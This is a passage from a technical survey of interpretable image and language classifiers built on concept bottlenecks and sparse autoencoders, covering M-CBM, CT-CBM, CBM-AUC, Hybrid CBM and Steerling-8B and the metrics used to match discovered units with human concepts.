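The concepts also depend on which models name and merge them. InternVL3.5 tended to give vaguer and more similar names, so M-CBM merged more of them. This left 195 concepts instead of 278 on CUB, 38 instead of 73 on skin lesions, and 1,768 instead of 2,648 on ImageNet. The change of text-embedding model may also have contributed, since M-CBM uses its similarity scores to decide which names to merge. If two units respond to different kinds of wing stripe but both get the name "striped wing", the new bottleneck has one unit for both and no longer distinguishes them.

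Other names combine several properties. For one image of a melanoma, the largest contribution came from "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation". It is unclear how GPT-4.1 should label a lesion with dark blotches and a regular border. The name is also close to a description of melanoma itself, so it doesn't explain much, even though it doesn't include the class name.

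M-CBM keeps a concept only if a language model can put it into words and recognise it in other images. A pattern with no familiar name may be labelled as the nearest familiar concept. The method may therefore also lose new concepts that people could have learned from networks that are better than them at a task.

M-CBM is therefore better suited to building a readable replacement for a classifier than to explaining the original. Even the replacement is only partly transparent, because people can read its head but not how it computes concept scores from an image. De Santis and colleagues note that there is still no systematic way to rule out that a unit relies on a spurious correlation.

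*AnyBottle* addresses doubtful names while keeping the SAE's own units. In each round, it finds the images where the bottleneck disagrees most with a black-box classifier, looks for regions that only the classifier uses, and adds the unit that best accounts for the disagreement. The resulting bottlenecks had an average of 145 units across six image datasets. This is few enough for an automated agent to test each name by generating or editing images, for example to see whether a unit responds to colour or shape. *AnyBottle* still recommends that a person check the names. If a unit responds to both red heads and red flowers, these checks may help people discover the flowers, but the unit will still respond to both.

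Whether M-CBM counts as unsupervised depends on the stage. The SAE finds concepts without concept labels, so its units are discovered concepts in the strict sense. The units in the final bottleneck are not, because they learn from explicit labels as in a supervised bottleneck, though GPT-4.1 provides the labels instead of human workers. LF-CBM similarly learns from CLIP's scores, but its list of concepts comes from a language model's general knowledge, while M-CBM's comes from the classifier's features. M-CBM is more accurately described as unsupervised discovery with machine supervision.

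### Replacing units with CLIP's text vectors

*Concepts from Representations* also replaces SAE units with descriptions, but without labelling any images. It trains an SAE on CLIP's image vectors. One language model then describes the top images for each unit, and another summarises the descriptions as candidate concepts and scores them. Candidates get a high score only if they are visible, help to distinguish the classes, and don't merely describe the background.

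The method repeatedly selects the passing candidate whose CLIP text vector most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors. It skips any candidate whose vector is already a combination of the selected ones. To classify an image, it writes the image's vector as a weighted sum of a few of the selected text vectors. The weights are the concept scores, and a linear head classifies the rebuilt vector.

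With a large CLIP model, accuracy averaged 87.0% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on the original vectors. As with DN-CBM, good reconstruction of those vectors almost guarantees similar accuracy, whatever the concepts mean. A concept can help rebuild an image's vector without being visible in the image. "An animal with a black-tipped tail" was among the top three concepts for both a cock and a Tibetan terrier, and another for the terrier was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

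In one study, 39 volunteers rated whether the concepts in each explanation were visible, described the image, and had a causal link to the class. They rated M-CBM's explanations higher than those based on concepts a language model had written without seeing the images, and higher than those from a version of M-CBM without the scoring step. Skin tumours were more difficult, because general language models may not know the right terms. Accuracy on them was 81.4%, compared with 83.2% for the linear classifier.

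### Building text concepts with a small language model

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) presents CT-CBM, a method for text classifiers that finds its concepts in the texts themselves. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small language model, lists the topics of each text. A clustering method groups similar topics, and Gemma names each group. For example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both go under "supernatural entities". A text has a concept if one of its topics belongs to that concept's group, so Gemma needs to read each text only once, however many concepts there are.

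Bhan and colleagues use the classifier's features to help decide which concepts to keep. They compute a direction for each concept by subtracting the average features of texts without the concept from those of texts with it. They then multiply a score for how much the direction matters to the classifier's prediction by a score for how well it detects the concept.

The bottleneck starts with enough concepts to cover at least 99% of the training texts and grows in rounds. In each round, the researchers train it with and without an extra connection that lets information other than the concepts reach the prediction. Once the version without the connection reaches 95% of the other's performance, they stop adding concepts and remove the connection.

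This produced very small bottlenecks. With the language model BERT as the backbone, 12 concepts were enough for 90.6% accuracy on the AG News collection of articles, compared with 91.0% for the black-box model. Correcting four concept scores per text raised accuracy to 91.8%. On medical abstracts, however, accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 62.7% for the black-box model.

These results come from CT-CBM's main tests, where the bottleneck learned from labels made by asking the language model about each concept in each text. This takes more compute than CT-CBM's own labelling method. With those labels, its concept predictions on AG News had an F1 of 74.5%, compared with 52.1% with its own labels. One likely reason is that CT-CBM counts a concept as absent whenever Gemma did not list it among a text's topics, even if the text mentions it. M-CBM avoids this error by skipping unlabelled pairs.

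The names can also be hard to relate to the class. In one AG News article, changing "stock" to "man" made the model switch its prediction from "Business" to "Sport". The explanation showed a shift from "Financial terms related to money" to "Acronyms/initials". Bhan and colleagues present this as a way to see that the model misread the change, but a reader cannot tell why acronyms should count as evidence for sport, or whether that unit responds to acronyms at all.

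## Mixing labelled and discovered concepts in CBM-AUC and Steerling-8B

CT-CBM loses its extra connection at the end of training, but other models permanently keep unlabelled units alongside their labelled concepts. These units supply information that the labelled concepts lack.

For example, if two species of tern have the same labels for all 112 CUB concepts, even a head given perfect concept scores can only guess between them. A discovered unit might separate the pair without anyone having to think of the missing concept or label it.

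The simplest extra route bypasses the concepts. The post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) takes its concepts from ConceptNet and scores them with CLIP. A variant, PCBM-h, adds a second linear classifier that reads CLIP's image vector directly, and sums the two sets of class scores. *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (Liu, Zhang and Gu, 2025) reported 56.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for PCBM and 69.9% for PCBM-h. A plain linear classifier on the same image vectors reached 70.1%. PCBM-h's second classifier could do as well as the plain one even if every concept had a weight of zero, so high accuracy in a mixed model is no evidence that the named concepts contribute much.

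### Adding discovered units in CBM-AUC

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, put labelled and discovered units in the same layer. They argue that people decide partly by know-how they cannot put into words, and they want the discovered units to play that role. Their model, CBM-AUC, combines a supervised bottleneck with SENN, which computes separate concept weights for each image.

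The original SENN could not run on large photographs with the researchers' hardware. Its decoder needed too many parameters, and its stability loss required the response of every concept score to every pixel. Their modified version, M-SENN, changes both parts:

- **A discriminator replaces the decoder.** This small network receives one image's concept scores together with backbone features, which come either from the same image or from a different one. It should output 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a mismatched pair. It can succeed only if the concept scores keep information specific to the image.
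- **The concept scores and the weights share a backbone.** Both now depend on the image only through the backbone's features, so the stability loss can measure responses to those features instead of to pixels. On CUB, this shrinks the table of responses to 1.4% of its former size.

CBM-AUC adds a concept loss for the labelled units and takes SENN's weighted sum over both labelled and discovered units. For each CUB image, the model keeps the half of the discovered units with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero.

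| Model | Labelled units | Discovered units | Task error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised CBM | 112 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| M-SENN | 0 | 256 | 0.191 | 0.053 |
| CBM-AUC | 112 | 16 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| CBM-AUC | 112 | 144 | 0.177 | 0.028 |

Lower is better in both error columns. The task error is the share of test images that a model misclassified, so 0.177 means an accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 80.1% for the supervised CBM. Sawada and Nakamura describe the concept figures as root mean squared errors. But Koh and colleagues' supervised model got about 3% of the labels wrong, which would give a root mean squared error of at least 0.087, so these figures may be error rates instead. M-SENN's units do not correspond to particular attributes, so its concept error comes from a linear model fitted to predict the attributes from the units.

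With just 16 discovered units, CBM-AUC achieved most of its gain over the supervised CBM. Some of that gain may come from CBM-AUC's weights, which change with the image, unlike those of a standard CBM. The comparison does not separate this effect from that of the discovered units.

Sawada and Nakamura also tested CBM-AUC with fewer labelled concepts. They removed labelled concepts at random and replaced each with a discovered unit, keeping the total at 112 units. The error of a supervised CBM rose steeply as it lost concepts, while CBM-AUC's hardly changed. They then found the unit that correlated best with each human concept and averaged the squared correlations. This average fell about as fast in CBM-AUC as in the supervised CBM, so the discovered units had preserved accuracy without rediscovering the missing concepts. Accuracy alone would therefore not show that the explanations were losing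 named concepts.

A second experiment used images from driving videos, with 21 labelled concepts, such as "traffic light is green", and four possible actions. Adding nine discovered units raised the average F1 for the actions from 0.610 to 0.658. Heat maps suggested that labelled units responded to sensible parts of the image, such as the car ahead. One discovered unit responded to traffic signs, signals and cars at the same time. Sawada and Nakamura call separating such mixtures an open problem.

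### Translating learned vectors into text in Hybrid CBM

A discovered unit would be more useful in a mixed model if it had a name like the others. Liu and colleagues try to name these units in Hybrid CBM, which has two banks of concepts, equal in size by default, in CLIP's shared space for images and text. For the fixed bank, GPT-3.5 writes 500 phrases per class, and the method keeps a few of them. The vectors in the other bank start at random and change during training. An image's score for a concept is the dot product of the image's vector and the concept's vector, scaled to length 1, and a linear head turns the scores into classes.

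Each learned vector belongs to one class. Besides the classification loss, three losses shape these vectors:

- The discriminability loss moves a vector towards images of its own class and away from other images. It also aims for a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the text vector of the class name.
- The orthogonality loss keeps the vectors of one class different from one another and from the fixed concepts.
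- The alignment loss makes the learned vectors as a group spread through the space in much the same way as the text vectors in the fixed bank.

After training, a version of GPT-2 writes a phrase for each learned vector. Liu and colleagues had trained this version to turn CLIP vectors back into text. To check the phrases for CUB, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted one of the classes. They also gave GPT-4o an image from each class and asked whether the model's top five phrases were at all related to it.

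| Concepts | Fit a class | Related to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5, best selection method | 38.3% | 48.5% |
| Written by GPT-3.5, chosen at random | 30.9% | 47.3% |
| Learned, classification loss only | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Learned, all losses | 32.8% | 46.2% |

With the classification loss alone, the model was 84.6% accurate, but its learned vectors produced almost no relevant phrases. Adding the other losses made the vectors much easier to put into words. Their phrases were then nearly as relevant as the written ones, and accuracy fell only to 84.5%. However, more than half of the written phrases failed GPT-4o's lenient test, so they were a low standard for comparison.

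The losses also draw the learned concepts towards the class itself. Their average cosine similarity to the class name was 0.40, compared with 0.19 for the written concepts. A vector close to "Laysan albatross" will probably yield a phrase that fits the class but explains little. As in DN-CBM, every vector gets a phrase, even if no good one exists.

When training data are plentiful, keeping the written concepts doesn't improve accuracy. Over ten datasets with ten concepts per class, Hybrid CBM reached 84.3% with only written concepts and 87.1% with only learned ones, the same as a plain linear classifier. But with only one training image per class, the mixed model averaged 58.6% over 11 datasets, compared with 52.3% for the plain classifier, probably because the phrases and class names add knowledge that a single image doesn't contain.

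### The three parts of Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is a language model with eight billion parameters that mixes labelled and discovered concepts. The company Guide Labs developed it and reported all the results below. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an early version of the design. The release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), presents it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token (a word or part of a word) to its context, to concepts and to training data. The model learns to fill in hidden tokens from the surrounding text, which amounts to classification with about 100,000 classes.

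The concept labels are machine-generated, as in M-CBM, because more than a trillion tokens is too much text to label by hand. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a language model first tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million different tags. The company clustered the tags, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller network then learned to assign these concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages.

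In a small test over 34 concepts, human raters gave the machine's concept names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The raters saw words typical of a concept's passages and scored several possible names without knowing who had written them. The assignment of concepts to new passages was less reliable. A language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at an average of 2.94 out of 5.

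At each position in a text, the network's last layer produces a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Two small networks, f and g, turn it into concept scores between 0 and 1:

k = σ(f(h)) for the 33,732 labelled concepts, and u = σ(g(h)) for 101,196 discovered concepts.

Each labelled concept i has a learned vector Kᵢ, and each discovered concept j has a vector Uⱼ. The model adds them up in proportion to their scores and assigns whatever is missing to a residual, ε:

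- k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …
- û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …
- ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer receives the sum h̄ = k̂ + û + ε. In the final model, only the 32 highest-scoring labelled concepts and the 128 highest-scoring discovered ones contribute at each position.

Substituting the third line into the sum gives h̄ = h, so the output layer receives exactly what it would receive without any concepts. The concept module splits the hidden state into parts but does not restrict what passes through, so Steerling-8B is not a CBM in the strict sense.

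The version that Ismail and colleagues described had no residual, so its output layer received only k̂ + û. Guide Labs compared the two designs in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Without the residual, the loss on new text was clearly higher from the start, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. The company kept the residual because nobody knew how this gap would grow in a larger model.

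### The losses that separate the parts

During its main training, Steerling-8B had three losses in addition to the ordinary loss for predicting tokens.

**The concept loss** compares the labelled concepts' scores with the machine labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model first computes the probability that a concept c occurs at least once among the passage's tokens t:

1 − (1 − k_c,1)(1 − k_c,2)(1 − k_c,3) …

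If a concept scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on a passage's three tokens, its score for the whole passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes this score towards 1 if the passage has the concept's label and towards 0 otherwise.

**The reconstruction loss** trains the discovered part to represent what the labelled part leaves out. Let k̂_true be the labelled part computed from the machine labels instead of the predicted scores. The loss is the squared distance between û and h − k̂_true. If û equals this target and the predicted scores match the machine labels, the residual is zero.

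**The independence loss** penalises correlations between the two parts. Over a batch of B positions, it equals

‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(B − 1)),

where Φ and Ψ hold the values of k̂ and û minus their averages, and d is 4,096. It is zero when no entry of k̂ correlates with any entry of û. Correlations between the parts rose late in training, so Guide Labs added a second term in a final stage, called mid-training, to keep the residual uncorrelated with the labelled part as well.

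Training randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model cannot depend on it entirely. Training also builds k̂ from the labels instead of the predicted scores, always at first, then half of the time, and not at all by the end of mid-training. Using the labels gives the scores less opportunity to pick up unrelated information.

A unit can satisfy the concept loss without locating its concept anywhere, because a score of only 0.02 on each of 150 tokens gives a combined probability of 0.95. The loss also treats a missing label as absence of the concept, although Ismail and colleagues stress that it means "unknown".

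A deeper problem with the discovered concepts is that the reconstruction and independence losses depend only on the sum û, not on the individual units. Any other set of units with the same sum would do equally well, which is the same ambiguity as in the rotated bird concepts. The limit of 128 active units and the range from 0 to 1 rule out many alternatives, but neither loss encourages one unit per human concept. The independence loss separates discovered concepts from labelled ones but doesn't separate the discovered concepts from one another.

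### How a token's score splits into contributions

The output layer has a weight vector W_y for each token y and scores the token with a dot product. Because h̄ is a sum, the score splits exactly:

score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

Each of the first two terms is a sum of contributions from single concepts. Labelled concept i contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y). If its score kᵢ is 0.8 and Kᵢ·W_y is 1.5, it adds 1.2 to the token's score.

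Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction passes through the concepts by adding up the absolute values of the three terms and taking the first two terms' share of the total. This share was 85.1% before mid-training and 87.6% afterwards, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. Guide Labs calls the residual a "small correction term" in the model's software documentation.

Measuring the concepts' share without regard to sign can hide how much the residual contributes to the final score. Suppose the labelled part adds 4 to a token's score, the discovered part subtracts 3 and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share is then (4 + 3)/(4 + 3 + 1), or 87.5%, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

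The published share also combines labelled and discovered concepts. Training makes the discovered part reproduce whatever the labelled part leaves over, so the combined share could be high even if the labelled concepts contributed very little. The share of the labelled part alone would be more informative for a user who wants explanations in familiar terms.

### What the discovered concepts represent

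To interpret a discovered concept, Guide Labs multiplies the concept's vector by each token's weights and looks at the tokens with the highest results, which are the ones the concept makes more likely. The company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, words meaning "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, typing errors and broken characters. Several of these concern the form of a text more than its subject, so a list of topics could easily have missed them.

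The company then scored all concepts in two ways. A coherence score computed from the model's own vectors was mostly between 0.35 and 0.45 for labelled concepts and between 0.20 and 0.30 for discovered ones. A language model also rated each concept from 0 to 10 after seeing its name and top tokens. It gave both groups about 7 to 8 for crispness and 5 to 7 for usefulness.

So the discovered concepts are probably not just noise, but neither score measures whether their names are right. The top tokens show how a concept affects the output, but not what activates it. A concept that promotes "colour" and "favourite" could respond to British authors, British topics or an earlier British spelling. To tell these apart, someone would have to read the texts that activate the concept, including those that activate it weakly. The human test of concept names covered only the labelled concepts.

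### Benchmark results and training compute

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with models of similar size, most of them from 2023 and 2024, and says those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model | Average of seven tests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
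| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is 6.2 points behind, or roughly the 10% the company states. It leads LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K. On the other six tests it averages 52.9, against 54.0 for LLaMA 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Mid-training, which included a large share of mathematical text, raised its GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4, so the lead probably comes more from the training data than from the concepts.

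To measure how the concept module affects performance, the company trained smaller models with and without it on the same data, using both diffusion models like Steerling-8B and ordinary models that predict the next token. It concludes that the module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount that does not grow with scale. But Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these runs, and there is no version of it without the module for comparison. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models, and its concept share was 87.6%, below the predicted 91.9%.

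This design should reduce performance only slightly, because the residual gives the output layer all the information the concepts miss. The concept losses and the random removal of the residual still affect how the network learns. The benchmarks do not measure how well the model would perform on its concepts alone.

### Steering tests

Steering means changing the model's output through a concept without rewriting the prompt. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrates this by turning the output of one generic prompt towards five subjects. The method adds a concept's vector to the hidden states at all positions that are still blank, in every layer from a chosen one onwards, so the change begins well before the concept module.

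The larger test covered 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each generated text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before mid-training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt, before mid-training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
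| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. Mid-training therefore included four short phases that taught the model to respond to the added vectors. One loss raised the added concept's score, and another raised the probability of words typical of that concept.

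Even after this practice, steering only matched the combined score that a simple prompt had achieved before the practice. The practice phases mainly made the text more readable. In a separate comparison of two shorter runs, they raised the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139 but the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244.

These tests show that the model can turn a concept's vector into text about that concept. They are weaker evidence about unsteered predictions, because the model was trained to respond to vectors that it would not otherwise receive.

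### Whether the named concept does the work

Training units to match labels can make a model look interpretable even when the named concepts contribute little to its predictions. The concept loss only trains each concept's score to match its label. The concept's vector could still have little effect on the output, or an effect unrelated to its name, while the prediction depends mainly on the discovered units or the residual.

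One of Guide Labs' own experiments shows that this danger is realistic. It compared two smaller models with the same concept loss. In one, the labels replaced the predicted scores at least half of the time throughout training, while in the other this replacement was gradually phased out. A language model then rated how well the tokens that each labelled concept promotes fit its name. The first model scored about 3.7 out of 5, close to Steerling-8B's 3.77, while the second stalled near 2.6. Agreement with the labels was therefore not enough to give the concepts the right effect, and the difference did not show up in text prediction, where the two models did equally well.

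The linear output path partly resolves the objection. Setting the score kᵢ to zero while leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score of token y by exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y). A concept with a large listed contribution therefore does affect the output, a guarantee that is usually missing when an explanation is fitted to a finished model.

However, the result holds only if the other parts stay fixed. If the model recomputed the residual after the change, ε would grow by kᵢKᵢ, h̄ would again equal h, and the output would stay the same. The split would also be exact if every concept vector were random, because the residual would make up the difference. Guide Labs acknowledges that an exact split can still be uninformative in practice if the residual dominates, so it measures the concepts' share.

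The path also begins only after the network has done nearly all its computation. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the model advised against it, and the largest contributions came from "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These topics are already obvious from the answer, and the contributions do not explain why the model advised caution instead of recommending the purchase. An earlier layer may already have determined the word "risk", in which case the concept's score reflects that choice more than it explains it.

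The path also does not determine what a concept means. Guide Labs gives the example of a unit called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution would be numerically correct, but its name would be incomplete. A concept's vector can also have effects that the concept's name does not suggest. When the company subtracted the vector for a publishing concept, words such as "Publisher" and "ISBN" became less likely, as intended, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. It now subtracts only the effects on words that the concept promotes, which improves the output but leaves the vector unchanged.

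Training a second model on shuffled concept labels would directly test whether the size of a labelled concept's contribution to the output is evidence that the named concept matters. It would not be if the second model's labelled concepts contributed about as much as Steerling-8B's do.

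## How well discovered units match human concepts

Unlike Steerling-8B's labelled concepts, discovered concepts come without labels, so researchers have to work out after training which human concept each one matches, if any. They have used five main methods, and a unit can do well on one and badly on another.

### Five ways to match units with concepts

| Evidence | Systems | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
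| Images that activate the unit most | SENN, UCBM | How the unit responds to all other images |
| Overlap with concept labels | BotCL, LCBM, DN-CBM | Meaningful concepts that nobody labelled |
| Similarity between a dictionary vector and a word | DN-CBM | Concepts without a suitable word, and whether the thing named is visible |
| Description by a language model | M-CBM, Steerling-8B | Properties that the language model overlooks or cannot name |
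| Judgements by people | BotCL, LCBM, UCBM, DN-CBM | Cues that people do not notice |

Descriptions and human judgements of a unit usually start from the images that activate it most, so they share the first method's weakness. Ten images are 0.02% of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, and the pattern people see in them may not be the one the unit responds to.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, for SAE units that respond to tokens beginning with a particular letter. The unit for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The unit's real concept was closer to "this letter near the start".

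Tests with equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples can also make a description look better than it is. Suppose a description correctly classifies 90% of the images that activate a unit and 90% of those that don't. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 90%. But if only 1,000 of 100,000 images activate the unit, the description matches 900 of them along with 9,900 others, so its F1 is 0.15.

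Concept labels for every image avoid this problem, but a unit counts as a failure if its concept is not on the list of labels. BotCL's unit for a missing stroke in a 7, for example, would score badly against almost any list. A unit can also score well by detecting something that merely accompanies a labelled concept. For example, a unit that detects water will overlap well with the label "webbed feet".

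### Three ways to pair units with labels

Even with complete labels, the result depends on how researchers pair units with concepts. Suppose two units have these F1 scores:

| | Wing | Beak |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Unit B | 0.70 | 0.10 |

- **Free best match** gives each concept its best unit, even if another concept already uses it. Both concepts get unit A, and the average is (0.80 + 0.75)/2 = 0.775.
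- **Greedy pairing** takes the highest score in the table, removes that unit and concept, and repeats. It pairs A with "wing", which leaves B for "beak", and the average is (0.80 + 0.10)/2 = 0.45.
- **Optimal one-to-one pairing** picks the combination with the highest total. Pairing A with "beak" and B with "wing" gives an average of (0.75 + 0.70)/2 = 0.725.

For larger tables, the Hungarian algorithm finds the optimal pairing without trying every combination. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) uses greedy pairing for units learned without labels, ranking pairs by how well the unit predicts the concept.

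The free best match score doesn't show that one unit serves both concepts. Greedy pairing makes it look as if the model has hardly learned "beak", although unit A detects it fairly well. Optimal pairing gives a fair total but matches unit A to "beak" when it responds slightly better to wings. None of the three averages shows that unit A does not distinguish wings from beaks, which is the most useful fact in the table. Reporting the whole table, or a purity measure like the one in BotCL's test with shapes, would show it.

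One-to-one pairing also leaves most units in a large bottleneck unevaluated. If a model has 8,192 units and 112 concepts are labeled, 8,080 units stay unpaired, and the model could get a perfect score even if none of those units meant anything.

### Matches that arise by chance

A larger pool of units offers more chances of an accidental match. If each unit responded to a random selection of the 200 bird species in CUB, none would have anything to do with a concept present in some of the species. Even so, the best of 50 such units would typically have a correlation of about 0.16 with the concept, and the best of 8,192 would have a correlation of about 0.27.

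Researchers can estimate chance agreement by shuffling the concept labels between species and repeating the whole search with the same units. Any agreement that remains is due to chance. Shuffling labels between individual photographs would underestimate it, because CUB's usual concept labels are the same for every photograph of a species. For the same reason, the pairs of units and concepts must be scored on species that were not used to choose them. An accidental match with a set of species would carry over to new photographs of those species.

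F1 also needs a baseline for each concept. A unit that is active for every image has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of images that contain the concept. This baseline is 0.33 for a concept present in 20% of images and 0.67 for one present in half of them.

A stricter control replaces the discovered units with the same number of random directions in the backbone's features, or with units from an untrained network. This matters because SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that seemed to find responses to social emotions in a dead salmon because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

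A unit that responds to yellow birds does not prove that the network learned the concept, because yellow and black birds have different pixels and even a random network preserves some of that difference. LCBM's average F1 of 0.55 on the bird attributes would be weak evidence of learned concepts if random directions reached 0.50, but much stronger evidence if they reached only 0.20.

### The Concept Alignment Score

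F1 requires a yes-or-no answer from each unit, but some models represent a concept with a whole vector. *Concept Embedding Models* therefore introduced the Concept Alignment Score (CAS), which measures whether images with similar representations also have the same concept label. Its calculation has three steps:

1. For each concept i, a clustering method divides the N test images into ρ clusters according to the model's representation of that concept.
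2. The homogeneity of the clusters is h = 1 − H(Cᵢ | Πᵢ)/H(Cᵢ). Here H(Cᵢ) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the concept's labels, and H(Cᵢ | Πᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains when the cluster of each image is known.
3. CAS is the average of h over all concepts and over numbers of clusters from 2 to N. In practice, the calculation skips most of these numbers to save time.

Suppose half of 100 photographs show a red head, so H(C) is 1 bit. If the photographs are split into two clusters of 50, with 45 of the red heads in one and 5 in the other, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and h is 0.53. The value of h would be 1 if each cluster contained only one kind of photograph, and 0 if both were half red heads.

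The score h depends on the number of clusters. It is 1 for any representation when every image has its own cluster, so scores are comparable only when computed with the same number of clusters.

CAS has a more serious problem on CUB. If the clusters correspond to species, every photograph in a cluster has the same label for every concept, and h is 1 throughout. A vector that encodes only the species could therefore get a high score for "striped wing", "long bill" and every other attribute. LCBM's lead on this measure is hard to interpret because its vectors are easily large enough to encode the species. CAS also requires researchers to pair discovered units with human concepts, so any problems with their pairing method affect the score.

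### Splitting, absorption and many-to-many matches

One-to-one matching assumes that each human concept should have one unit. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption and treat both concepts and units as sets. "Red head" is the set of all inputs that show a red head, and a unit is the set of inputs that activate it. They distinguish three ways in which a unit, or several units acting together, can learn a concept:

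- **Detection** means that all inputs with the concept activate the unit. Other inputs may activate it too, so a unit that is always active detects every concept.
- **Separation** means that all inputs with the concept activate the unit and no other inputs in the data do.
- **Approximation** compares the two sets across the whole feature space, including regions where there are no data, and allows an error of up to ε.

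A unit can therefore separate red heads perfectly in the available photographs and still respond to a red hat in a new one.

Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces one broad unit with several narrow ones. Suppose a unit for red heads splits into one for heads in profile and one for heads seen from the front. If each detects half of the photographs of red heads and no others, each has an F1 of 0.67. A score that matches each concept to a single unit would therefore drop, even though the two units together cover the concept perfectly.

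Feature absorption occurs when a narrow unit activates in place of a broader one on inputs where both should activate. Suppose a quarter of the red heads in a dataset belong to red-headed woodpeckers, which have their own unit. The sparsity penalty is higher when both units are active, so training may leave the red-head unit at zero for woodpeckers. If that unit were correct on all other images, its F1 would still be 0.86. But the explanation for a woodpecker would omit its red head, and setting the red-head unit to zero would not change the model's prediction for that bird.

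In Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that absorption is often messier than this. One SAE's unit for the letter "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with "s", and 306 of them activated a unit for the fragment "st" instead. That unit also responded to "estanding", so it was not simply a narrower version of the "s" unit. Across 36 SAEs, only 5% of the units chosen for a letter roughly matched it. First letters may be an unusually hard test, since there is little reason for a language model to represent them as more important than other parts of a word.

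The correspondence can also be many-to-many. Three units may all respond to tigers while one of them also responds to cars. The best unit for "tiger" may then have "car" as its own best match. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial overlapping concepts by finding the best units for a concept and then the concept that best fitted those units. The second step gave a different concept in 80% to 83% of cases for broad concepts whose units also covered another concept completely, but in less than 5% of cases for the narrower concepts covered in this way.

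Combining units can improve the match. In an SAE with ReLU activations on features from the image network DINOv3, using five units together raised the F1 for tench, a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. Each unit responded to many other things, but few other pictures activated all five. Single units often did better in SAEs that keep only the k largest activations. One such unit gave the best score across both designs for 12 of 15 image and text classes.

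Splitting may also be temporary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a network's features are built from a fixed set of basic concepts and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, a broad concept that splits as an SAE grows should return once the SAE has room for both the broad unit and the narrow ones. They observed this in some cases, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on two text-embedding models. For word beginnings, places and species, the two largest sizes recovered both broad and narrow concepts best.

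### Whether a second training run finds the same units

If an SAE recovered a fixed set of concepts from a backbone, another training run should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the units of two runs one-to-one, once by their encoder weights and once by their dictionary vectors. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison. Matching each unit to its most similar counterpart, without requiring one-to-one pairs, gave almost the same result.

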